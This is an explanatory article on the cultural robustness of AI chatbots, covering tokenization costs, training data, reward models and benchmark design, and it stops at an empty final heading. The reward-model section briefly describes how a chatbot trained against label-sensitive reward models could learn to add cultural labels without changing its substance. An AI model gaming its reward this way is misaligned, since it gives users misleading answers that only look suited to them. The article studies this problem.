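# Cultural robustness of general-purpose AI models and developers' responsibility for it

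## What cultural robustness means

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer requests from people all over the world, and the quality of the answers depends partly on who is asking. Suppose a woman in Ohio and a man in Chennai, in southern India, each ask the same model to plan a Saturday dinner for eight guests. The man mentions that his mother is bringing poriyal, a Tamil dish of dry-fried vegetables. The model suggests a beef roast and red wine to both of them, with oven temperatures in Fahrenheit. This is about what the woman wanted. The recipe is accurate and would work for the man too, but several people at his table may well not eat beef or drink alcohol, and his oven is marked in Celsius.

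Cultural robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy, usefulness, safety and intended conduct when users' language, country, customs or values change. "Intended conduct" means what the developer wants the model to do and to refuse. This definition of cultural robustness is a working one, because researchers have not agreed on a definition and are unlikely to while they disagree about what culture is. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, want language technologies to be "robust to cultural differences between user bases", but they spend much of the paper showing that their field has no shared idea of what those differences are. The drop in quality between Ohio and Chennai is a performance gap. A default assumption is the country, custom or value that a model takes for granted when the user names none, as in the Ohio dinner example.

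A few other terms recur in this subject. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training covers the later stages, in which example answers and people's ratings shape how the model behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A deployer is an organisation that builds a product on a model someone else trained, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot.

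### The same sums with different names

Some papers use "robustness" for something much smaller than the working definition, namely whether a score holds still when testers change the surface of a question. The clearest case is arithmetic. Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, started from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems full of American names, dollars and baseball tickets, and made versions of its 1,319 test questions for India, China, Korea, Japan and a pan-African setting. One language model swapped the names, places, foods and currencies for placeholders, a second filled the placeholders with local equivalents, and three annotators checked the results. The numbers and the steps stayed as they were, so a model that is really doing the arithmetic should score the same on every version. For each culture the quantity of interest is

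Δ = accuracy on the US original − accuracy on the adapted version

and a Δ reliably above zero means that the setting matters.

Scores often fell on the culturally adapted versions. Of the six open models tested, Llama 3.1 8B did worst. Averaged over five ways of prompting, it scored 13 percentage points lower on the African version than on the original and almost 9 lower on the Japanese one. Gemma 3 27B hardly changed, and did slightly better on the Chinese version than on the original. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, ran a similar test on 14 models, including closed commercial ones, with settings from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. The drops ranged from 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. All of these models are now old, and one of the strongest barely slipped, so there isn't much reason to expect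 a current frontier model to get a sum wrong because it contains a Somali name.

It's also unclear how much of the gap is due to culture. Karim and colleagues point out that models have probably seen the original GSM8K questions in training because the benchmark is so widely used, which would give the US version an advantage unrelated to culture. Some of the adapted questions are also odd. One Pakistani version replaces chocolate bars with sai bhaji, a stew of spinach and lentils, so two people go door to door selling boxes of stew. A model might get that question wrong because the scenario is strange, which could confuse a Pakistani child too. Cultural unfamiliarity plausibly explains part of the drop, but the whole Δ shouldn't be read as a measure of it.

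*MCEval* (2025) uses "robustness" in yet another sense, to mean that a model's answers to questions about culture stay the same when the questions are rephrased. Both uses fit the working definition but leave most of it out. For example, a model could do arithmetic correctly in every cultural setting and still make a cultural mistake such as sending beef to Chennai.

### Fluency, knowledge, competence and alignment

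Four things get run together in discussions of whether a model "works" in a country. Fluency in a language is the ability to produce correct, natural text in it. Knowledge of a culture is a stock of true facts about how some group of people lives: what they eat, which festivals they keep. Cultural competence is the ability to notice that a request depends on culture, work out which culture, and answer fittingly; some authors call it cultural intelligence. Cultural alignment is the match between the values a model expresses and those of a given population, which researchers usually measure with surveys. (Usage wobbles here. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, found authors who also count knowledge, art, law and custom under alignment.)

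Fluency is the part of cultural robustness that users most easily mistake for the whole, because they see it first. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) told three models, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as a primary-school teacher in a named country and adapt 60 maths problems for the pupils there, in seven languages. The output looked fine at a glance, but Bengali versions for children in India had prices in taka, the currency of Bangladesh, and an Easter egg hunt became an activity for Eid. The models readily changed names, foods and currencies but tended to keep deeper features, such as the American system of school grades. Plain machine translation does worse. In an example from *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), a query about returning bottles on a road trip was translated into Korean but kept its US highways and miles. Fixing it required localization,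 which means adapting content to a country's language, law and customs. The editors used Korean routes, metric units and Korea's recycling rewards.

A model's knowledge of different cultures can also vary when the language stays the same. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) kept the questions in English and changed only the culture they were about. Models did best on questions about American life and worse on those about life in Spain and among the Sundanese (a people of western Java), a difference that their command of English can't explain.

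The gap between knowledge and competence is subtler. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) shows it with conversations that contain small hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop or the format of a phone number, before the user asks for a temperature, a distance or a price in a picture. The models could name the country roughly 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. Yet when they simply answered the question, they often gave units that this user wouldn't use. They had the facts and could infer the country, but they didn't combine the two unless the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering. A model would fail in the same way if it gave a recipe in Fahrenheit to a man who had mentioned his mother's poriyal, a South Indian dish.

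Alignment is a separate property, which Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) define in *Multilingual != Multicultural* as reproducing the spread of opinion in a population. For example, some Danes oppose abortion, but the issue divides Denmark much less than it divides the United States, and an aligned model's answers should reflect that. They found no consistent link between how well a model handles a language and how closely the values it expresses match those of the language's speakers. Alignment also wouldn't guarantee the rest of cultural robustness. A model could match Danish opinion closely and still tell a Dane in an emergency to dial 911 instead of 112, while a model that matches Iranian survey answers badly could still explain well how an Iranian host expects a guest to behave.

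### What should stay the same and what should change

A culturally robust model keeps some answers the same across languages and changes others to fit the culture. In most of engineering, by contrast, a robust system is one whose output doesn't change when you disturb it. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) divides questions into universal and culturally adaptive ones. "What percentage of the body is water?" is universal and should get the same answer in every language. The right answer to "What is the emergency number?" depends on where the person is, so a model that gives everyone 911 is dangerous even though it is consistent. The two goals also conflict. Han and colleagues tested four methods that push a model to treat different languages alike. On average, each method raised the model's scores on general academic questions but lowered its scores on questions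 about local everyday life.

Six requests, sorted:

| Request | Should the answer change with culture? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of the body is water? | No | Bodies are the same everywhere. |
| Split a bill of 2,400 among eight people. | No | It's 300, in rupees or in dollars. |
| How do I make a nerve agent at home? | No | The harm is as grave in any language, so the model should refuse in all of them. |
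| What number do I call in an emergency? | Yes | Countries have different numbers. |
| How should I disagree with my boss in a meeting? | Yes | Workplaces differ in how openly people contradict a superior. |
| Is it wrong for my sister to have an abortion? | Disputed | Medical facts hold, the law varies, and people disagree about the rest. |

The abortion question has medical, legal and moral parts. The procedure is the same in Copenhagen and Texas, but the law differs, and people disagree about the morality. If a model should reflect the values of the society it is serving, a Dane might reasonably get a more relaxed answer to the moral part than a Texan. If it owes everyone the same even-handed account, varying the answer by nationality looks like a mistake, and slightly insulting to a Danish woman who opposes abortion and already knows what most of her neighbours think. The working definition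 doesn't settle this, because it covers whether a model keeps its intended conduct but not what that conduct should be.

Even in the clear rows of the table, often only part of the answer stays fixed. A model can refuse the same request everywhere but give a different helpline depending on the place. Mwesigwa (2025) discusses this point in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, drawing on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that cultural universals must exist because people from different cultures could not otherwise communicate. Mwesigwa agrees, but says that listing the universals matters less than understanding how each one relates to its local forms.

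### Sensing, scoping and fluency

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google Research, gives the most detailed account of competence. It breaks competence into three capabilities that a model needs in sequence.

Cultural sensing is detecting that a request depends on culture. The paper calls such requests culturally laden and the rest culturally agnostic. "What is a typical breakfast dish?" is laden even though it names no culture, while a question about the boiling point of water is agnostic. Some requests fall between the two. A haiku, for example, has the same structure everywhere, but Japanese poets count morae, short units of sound, while English-language poets traditionally count syllables.

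Cultural scoping means working out which culture a request concerns, or whether it applies worldwide. The cue may be explicit ("in Tokyo"), implicit ("poriyal" suggests a Tamil setting, and "flat" for a home suggests one outside America) or contextual, from earlier conversation or the user's IP address. Cues can conflict, as when someone with a US IP address writes "flat", so a model also needs to judge how certain its inference is. When there is no cue, it should say that the question is ambiguous instead of defaulting to a Western answer. For example, whether chips are served hot or cold depends on whether the user is in Britain or the United States.

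Cultural fluency, which is separate from fluency in a language, is the ability to give an answer that fits the culture once it is clear which culture applies. It has three parts. Epistemic fidelity means having accurate and sufficient facts. Representational richness means showing the variety within a culture, so that an answer about "a typical breakfast in India" includes parathas in the north and idli or dosa in the south. Pragmatic proficiency means matching content, tone and register to the occasion. For example, a literal translation of "no worries" does not belong in a formal Japanese business email.

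The Chennai dinner request can go wrong in each of these ways. If sensing fails, the model treats the request as a matter of portions and cooking times and suggests the beef roast. Dev and colleagues give a similar example, a meal plan with a taboo ingredient. If sensing works but scoping fails, the model narrows the context only to India, and the menu puts butter chicken and naan, which are north Indian restaurant food, alongside a Tamil vegetable dish. Even if both work, the response can fail in three other ways. Epistemic fidelity fails when the menu lists rasam, a thin peppery soup, as the dessert. Representational richness fails when the model suggests idli and dosa for every Tamil dinner, or assumes that all Tamil households are vegetarian, which they aren't. Pragmatic proficiency fails when the food is right but the draft invitation tells the host's father-in-law to "bring a bottle!"

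Distinguishing these failures is useful because they need different fixes. More facts about Tamil cooking won't help a model that doesn't detect when a question calls for them. But the framework has weaknesses. The authors say they built their catalogue of culture mainly from thought experiments about geographic cultures. Some of the answers they present as good are also close to the stereotypes the framework is supposed to catch. For example, the good answer to the question about disagreeing with a boss describes the Dutch as debating openly and the Japanese as waiting for a private moment.

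### Countries and lists of facts

That last example treats a country as a culture, and nearly all researchers in the field do something similar. The survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) found that researchers represent culture through demographic proxies, such as nationality, religion or age, and semantic proxies, such as food, etiquette or kinship terms. In a later survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% of papers used language as their main proxy, 22.2% used geography, and 5% used something else.

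But culture also varies widely within countries. Cultural Detective's *Biggest Culture Gaps Within Not Between Countries* reports a meta-analysis of 558 studies of work-related values, in which Bradley Kirkman, Vas Taras and Piers Steel found that over 80% of the differences lay within countries. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday customs. They counted a region as having an answer when at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and all five gave the same answer to only 52 of them (39.4%). The researchers then had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between regional answers with no region named. The models picked answers from North and Central India 30–40% more often than an even spread would predict.

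Five people per region is a small sample, and the scoring was strict ("silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as a disagreement), so the headline number probably understates how much the regions share. They would still have to share much more before it made sense to treat India as a single unit for a task such as planning a dinner.

Smaller units wouldn't satisfy critics who object to treating culture as a list of facts. Zhou and colleagues make the sharpest version of this objection. Many datasets collect statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted" from online discussion, but people discuss the customs they have noticed. A Midwesterner who says "pop" for a fizzy drink unintentionally reveals where she's from, whereas the remark that Midwesterners say "pop" expresses a belief in circulation about them. A system that mines discussion for such remarks collects stereotypes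 and misses every custom too ordinary for anyone to mention. Stereotypes also outlast what they describe. People still picture the authentic Pittsburgher as a plain-living industrial worker, though many of the city's residents now work in hospitals and universities.

This argument is a strong objection to scraping the web for culture, but a weaker one to asking local people what they do, as the Indian study did. Orlowski and colleagues go further and reject the idea that culture is a sum of data points. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a wink and a twitch, which are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things, and conclude that only a particular exchange can be culturally aligned, never a model in general. This view has some merit for condolences and jokes, but it is harder to accept for emergency numbers, which are data points that a model should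 get right every time.

Mwesigwa criticizes language models for averaging ways of life, boosting the most common and shrinking the rest, as the softmax function does to a model's options when it turns raw scores into probabilities. Mwesigwa recommends starting evaluations by asking "when is culture?", meaning in which situations it comes to matter, instead of "what is culture?". This is close to what Dev and colleagues call sensing, though Mwesigwa offers no way to test for it.

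Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, start from a thought experiment. Two pairs of friends are stranded on two islands and write to each other by telegraph cable. A clever octopus that has never seen dry land taps the cable, learns the patterns of each pair's chatter, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one island. Then a new pair arrives with a different shared past. The octopus could deny that the newcomer's friend exists, bluff with the old patterns, or go back to listening on a fixed schedule. Saha and colleagues would rather it notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going, and learn the new one fast. They say language models now bluff with cultures they have seen little of. Models will always meet unfamiliar cultures, because any mix of region, age, faith and hobby can make a culture (one of their examples is dog lovers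 from Albuquerque) and all cultures change.

So they want models to have meta-cultural competence, an ability to cope with cultures outside the training data. One half is variational awareness, a grasp of how much practice differs even where the model can't say who does what. They measure it with entropy, a number for uncertainty that is zero when only one answer is possible. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left, so if nobody names a country the entropy should be

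H = −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) ≈ 0.92

and once somebody names Kenya it should fall to zero. Awareness is then the entropy without a country minus the entropy with one, averaged over questions, and it ought to be positive. For Llama 3.1 8B, on 25 questions and five countries, it was positive only for the United States (0.09). For Iran it was −0.29: hearing the country's name left the model less certain on average. With one small model and a wide scatter between questions this is a demonstration and no more, but it does pick up something that a count of correct answers would miss.

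The other half is what they call explication and negotiation, in which the system tells the user what it doesn't know about their culture and finds out with as few questions as possible. Zhou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. They would set general competence aside for now and aim for localization, where the builder specifies the application and audience in advance. A health chatbot, for instance, might do better to adapt to how well its users understand medicine than to their nationality. Localization suits a deployer, who usually knows who the customers are, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list its users. A model that asked what his guests don't eat would have helped the man in Chennai more than one that knew more about India.

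## How training produces cultural gaps

A model's cultural coverage can narrow at every stage of its development: when developers choose how to split text into pieces, during pre-training, and during post-training. The evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others.

### Splitting text into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes (the units in which computers store text). Most tokenizers are built with a procedure called byte pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until there are perhaps 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. This set of tokens then stays fixed. If the sample was mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words from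 a language that was rare in the sample stay split into fragments. Script also affects how many tokens a text needs, because an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic or Russian letter two, and a Chinese character three.

For University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), a teaching resource, staff counted the tokens in "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" and its translations:

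| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Mandarin | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Spanish | 17 | 13 | 19 |
| Russian | 28 | 14 | 27 |
| Japanese | 28 | 17 | 22 |
| Arabic | 34 | 19 | 32 |

Researchers call the ratio to English the tokenization premium:

P = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English, for the same content

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, so P also multiplies the price. The context window, the most text a model can handle at once, holds 1/P as much. For Arabic, P is about 2.6 with GPT-4, 1.5 with GPT-5 and 2.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and has a window of 130,000 tokens. Ten thousand copies of the English sentence would cost $1.30 and exactly fill the window. The same number in Arabic would cost $1.90 with GPT-5's tokenizer, with room for about 6,800 of them in the window,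 and $3.20 with Claude's, with room for about 4,100.

One sentence is a tiny sample, but larger tests also show that the difference has shrunk. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that the premium for Hindi fell from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 with GPT-4o's, and for Marathi from 5.04 to 1.82. The GPT-5 family uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026). Premiums were much higher with the older tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

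Progress has been uneven, though. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali text needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two families of open models that people can run on their own machines. A school in Bangladesh that chose an open model to avoid fees would need more memory and wait longer for responses. Yoruba needed the most tokens relative to English of any language tested on GPT-4o's tokenizer even though it uses the Latin alphabet, so script can't be the whole explanation.

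Splitting words into more tokens directly raises the price of using a model, but it is harder to say whether it also makes answers worse. In *The Token Tax* (2026), ten models answered exam-style questions in 16 African languages. For every model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. But the languages that tokenizers split most finely also tend to have the least training text, so the correlation can't separate the two effects. Training the same model twice with different tokenizers would be a better test.

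Tokenization also has more to do with language than with culture. A Mandarin speaker at the University of New Mexico had the word for "please" removed from the end of the translated sentence, because people wouldn't normally end such a request that way. The Arabic version is in the formal standard language, which few people would use at a ticket counter. Even if a tokenizer split every version equally well, the model would still have to learn these conventions from its training text.

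### What people have and haven't written down

Much of that text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives estimated shares of the archive by language. English has 41%, and German is next with 6%. Czech has about 65 times as much text per speaker as Arabic, with 1.15% of the archive for 10 million speakers, compared with 0.65% for some 370 million. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, has 0.0001%. English's share of websites rose slightly, from 49.2% in August 2025 to 49.5% a year later, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

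These are shares of the web, and a model's training text can differ considerably, because developers filter and reweight what they collect and the leading ones don't publish the mixture. Still, when Burkert and colleagues had over 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, the quality of the result rose closely with the logarithm of a language's web share (r = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). This is another correlation that may not be causal, since languages with a lot of web text also tend to have richer speakers and more attention from developers. The penalty for low-resource languages, those with little digital text, has been shrinking with successive releases.

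A culture's share of the training text can differ from its language's share. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but little web text, because the Philippine internet is largely in English, so a model probably learns much of what it knows about Manila from English pages. Text in a single language can also cover the places where it is spoken unevenly. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026), a study from the research lab of the AI company Cohere, labelled a sample of a large web dataset by the places it discusses. Of the Spanish pages with cultural content and an identifiable place, 31.5% were about Spain and 13.5% about Mexico, which has more than twice as many people. A model could learn excellent Spanish from these pages and still have a distorted picture of where Spanish speakers live.

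It also matters who writes the training text. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) traces cultural gaps through the whole process of building a model. The title loosely borrows psychology's term for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. In one of the paper's examples, an 11-year-old Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models and gets Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator whom Romanians overthrew in 1989, because he "played a significant role" in the country's history. He did, and a foreigner who writes about Romania is likely to mention him, whereas a Romanian parent asked for a role model would surely pick someone else. Training on text by outsiders could plausibly explain the mistake, but nobody has traced the answer back to its sources.

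Some of the cultural knowledge a model would need isn't on any web page. Mihalcea and colleagues point to people with little or no internet access, whom they put at 37% of the world's population using 2023 figures, and to languages without a written form, including sign languages. Orlowski and colleagues add that culture is partly embodied knowledge, which people gain by doing things and seldom put into words. For example, someone may know from growing up with a custom how many times a guest should refuse a second helping before accepting it, but may never have had a reason to write it down. Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses of websites it has missed, which will add more pages but can't supply this unwritten knowledge.

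### The cultural data funnel

In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example prompts and answers, train it on preferences between answers, and increasingly train it on worked reasoning. Many attempts to fix cultural mistakes come after these steps, such as telling the finished model to answer as a Kenyan would. They assume that the model learned the relevant knowledge in pre-training and only needs to be prompted for it. *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Cohere's August summary of its study, challenges that assumption, arguing that most of the cultural content drops out of the data between the first stage of training and the last.

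To measure this, Sahu and colleagues had Cohere's Command A model label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets by cultural content, subject, task and place. A separate program identified the language. Cultural content included facts (what a festival celebrates), social dynamics (how to approach strangers in America), preferences (a Briton's regret about Brexit) and stereotypes, along with anything that mentioned a culture's food, holidays or names. The table gives the percentage of items with cultural content in one dataset from each stage.

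| Subject | CulturaX (pre-training) | Dolci (fine-tuning) | UltraFeedback (preferences) | OpenThoughts (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 65.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 0.8 |
| Humanities and arts | 88.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 26.0 |
| Medicine | 30.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Part of the drop is due to the choice of subjects. Mathematics, which has little cultural content, makes up 42% of the Dolci sample and 89% of OpenThoughts. But the share of cultural content also falls within each subject. If Dolci had kept its mix of subjects but matched CulturaX's share of cultural content in each one, about 35% of its prompts would have cultural content. The mix therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall from 65% to 12%, and the rest comes from prompts that are less cultural than web pages on the same subject.

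The comparison is also uneven. The researchers labelled web pages in full but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long page is more likely to mention a holiday than a one-line request is. They also took equal numbers of pages from every language except English, so the 65% comes from a sample far more multilingual than the real web. A fairer comparison may be with ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with AI models, in which 23.9% of the user prompts had cultural content. That is about twice Dolci's share, a sizeable gap but much smaller than the one between 65% and 12%.

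Because the study labels only prompts and measures explicit mentions of culture, it also misses cultural assumptions in the example answers. "Plan a Saturday dinner for eight" would count as having no cultural content, yet an answer with a beef roast and red wine teaches the model a default. The labels are also noisy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among three human annotators about cultural content ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language, and Command A's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Such labels can support a difference as large as the one between Dolci and OpenThoughts, but not fine distinctions.

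Adding languages does little to fix the funnel. As the researchers added more, the number of places in the data kept growing, but the proportion of cultural content levelled off. Translating the same maths problem into sixty languages adds no cultural content. How people collected the data did make a difference. A multilingual community of volunteers wrote the prompts in the Aya dataset from scratch, and 68% of those prompts had cultural content. Aya has about 200,000 prompts, compared with Dolci's two million.

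To test whether this thinning makes models worse, Sahu and colleagues ran two experiments on small models from Cohere's Tiny Aya family. In the first, they further trained a finished model on only the cultural prompts from a translated version of Dolci. Its score rose by just 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms, and fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday local knowledge, and by 5 points in mathematics. This suggests that a shortage of cultural examples isn't the whole problem. In the second, they trained a model on the full dataset with the labels attached, so that it learned to state the place and the kind of culture before answering. It scored 8 points higher on NormAd and 1 point lower on BLEnD than a model trained on the same data without labels.

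The second result gives some support to the view the paper challenges. The labels added no new examples, so the model must already have had something to draw on that ordinary fine-tuning hadn't brought out. The result also fits the finding of Miao and colleagues that models apply what they know about a user's country when told to work out the user's background first. But the test of local facts didn't improve, and elicitation can't produce a fact the model never learned. It is probably enough to get a model to use Celsius for a French user, but not to get it to describe the customs of a district that hardly appears in the training text. Knowing how much cultural knowledge a model forgets during post-training would help to settle the matter, but Sahu and colleagues say they don't know. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados,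 2026) gives direct evidence that post-training changes cultural behaviour. It found that models' English answers concentrated on fewer countries after fine-tuning.

### What reward models reward

In one common form of post-training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model stands in for human judges, so when it wrongly gives a kind of answer high scores, the trained model learns to produce that kind of answer.

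Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested how well reward models recognize culturally suitable answers. They assembled 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with one suitable answer and three worse ones. They produced the worse answers by giving language models reference material that didn't match the prompt. The best reward model, a large Qwen3 model, picked the suitable answer 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reward models did best on safety and worst on values.

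A reward model can, however, pick the right answer for the wrong reason, so the researchers took 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and changed one thing at a time. An illustrative answer might say that in China, families give children money in red envelopes at New Year. Changing the envelopes to white, which people use at funerals, makes the answer wrong but keeps the label "in China". Deleting "in China" removes only the label. The researchers also tried translating and rephrasing the answers. A good reward model's score should change a lot when the custom changes and very little in the other three cases.

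Three of the ten reward models in this test based their scores more on whether the custom was right than on labels, language and wording. The other seven, which were also weaker on the main benchmark, did the reverse. Training a chatbot against one of those seven could teach it to describe a beef roast as "in keeping with Tamil tradition" without changing the dish.

To test whether the choice of reward model affects the model it trains, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with 17 different reward models and measured the results on cultural tasks. Reward models that had scored higher on the cultural benchmark produced better models, and their scores accounted for over 60% of the variation. The reward models also differed in size, training data and other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate cultural judgement as the cause. It also didn't show that reliance on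 labels, in particular, carries over into the trained model, though that is a plausible inference.

### Raters, tests and markets

Reward models learn to imitate the ratings of human annotators. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk, then the most popular site for such work, which found that 75% of the annotators were in the United States and 16% in India. These figures are old and are weak evidence about who rates answers for frontier developers today. Some ratings now come from AI models instead, as in UltraFeedback, and any cultural blind spots in those models could pass to the models trained on their ratings.

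Developers also try to do well on the benchmarks used to compare their models. Burkert and colleagues note that most multilingual benchmarks are translated English tests of knowledge or reasoning. These tests reward a model for knowing the same things in every language. In the reward-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested their own benchmark alongside M-RewardBench, a translation of an English benchmark for reward models. M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how the 17 trained models did on cultural tasks. A developer who used them to choose a reward model would learn almost nothing about how well it would train a model for such tasks. Benchmarks may also explain why reasoning data contains so much mathematics, since recent competition between models has centred on mathematics and code, but nobody has tested whether different benchmarks would have led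 developers to collect different data.

Mihalcea and colleagues argue that companies build for rich countries and major languages because they expect lower profits from small or poor communities, although the researchers suspect that companies underestimate some of the smaller markets. The pattern of investment partly fits this argument. Burkert and colleagues list ten languages that get dedicated post-training and evaluation from every major frontier lab. The list includes Korean, which has 80 million speakers, but not Indonesian, which has 200 million speakers and more web text. Profit could explain this difference, since South Korea is much richer than Indonesia. The list also includes Polish, which has 40 million speakers, and Arabic, whose speakers live in some very rich countries and some very poor ones. Companies' choices could also depend on where their researchers come from or which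 governments have asked for help, and no study has compared these explanations.

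## How cultural performance is measured

Developers can only fix performance gaps they know about, and a badly built test can hide a real gap or create a false one. To build and run a test, someone chooses the groups to compare, writes or translates questions, decides which answers count as right, grades the model's answers, and summarizes the grades in a few numbers.

### From groups to grades

If a test defines a cultural group too broadly, the group's members disagree about the right answers. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes SeaExam, a test for Southeast Asia, for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. A Malay Muslim and a Thai Buddhist might well disagree about what to serve a guest, and a test with one answer for the whole region would mark at least one of them wrong.

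A question written for one country may not make sense in another. BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge that Sahu and colleagues used, reuses questions across countries by translating them and swapping the country's name. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that this produced a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

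Machine translation adds faults of its own. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, audited machine translations of five English benchmarks into 20 European languages. In one benchmark, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, 327 of 10,042 questions had blank answer options in at least one language. An automatic quality check rated the German, Danish and Swedish translations highest and the Latvian ones lowest, so a model that does worse in Latvian may simply have had worse questions. (The check may also be less reliable in Latvian.)

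A benchmark's answer key depends on who writes it. A survey from Microsoft Research India, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), found that only 8 of 51 multilingual benchmarks report their annotators' backgrounds. Many questions also have no single right answer, such as one in the BLEnD benchmark about what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. If local people also fail a test, that is a sign of a bad answer key.

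Grading can be inaccurate even when the answer key is good. A program that looks for an exact word will reject a correct Turkish answer that puts the word in a different grammatical case. Human raters can also use the same scale differently. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores. If Japanese users rate a chatbot 3.4 out of 5 and Americans rate it 4.2, the answers it gave the Japanese users may be just as good. Asking raters which of two answers is better avoids most of this problem, but then the results only compare models within a country.

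### Averages, gaps and the worst-off group

Let s₁ to s_G be a model's scores for G groups, and let s_r be the score for the reference group, often US English. Four numbers summarize the result:

- Average: A = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_G) / G
- Gap for group g: D_g = s_r − s_g
- Worst-group score: W = the lowest of s₁, …, s_G
- Spread (standard deviation): S = √[((s₁ − A)² + … + (s_G − A)²) / G]

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on everyday advice in five countries, before and after an update. The figures are invented.

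| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States (reference) | 90 | 94 |
| Brazil | 80 | 86 |
| Indonesia | 72 | 79 |
| Egypt | 64 | 70 |
| Malawi | 54 | 46 |
| **Average** | 72 | 75 |
| **Largest gap** | 36 | 48 |
| **Worst-group score** | 54 | 46 |
| **Spread** | 12.5 | 16.5 |

A developer who looked only at the average would release the update, although it makes the chatbot wrong more often than right in Malawi. Weighting the average by users would hide the problem further. If the five countries had 50%, 25%, 15%, 8% and 2% of users, the weighted average would be about 87 instead of 82.

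The other measures can mislead too. A gap shrinks if the model gets worse for Americans. The worst-group score is sensitive to luck, especially with many groups and few questions. With 50 questions per country, Malawi's fall from 54 to 46 would mean only four fewer correct answers.

Gaps between countries' scores are also hard to interpret if each country has its own questions, because Malawi's questions might be harder. One remedy is to give the questions to local people and compare the model's score with theirs. Branco and colleagues mention a Persian test whose builders did this and found that the best model scored 11.3 points below the human score.

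### Accuracy and consistency

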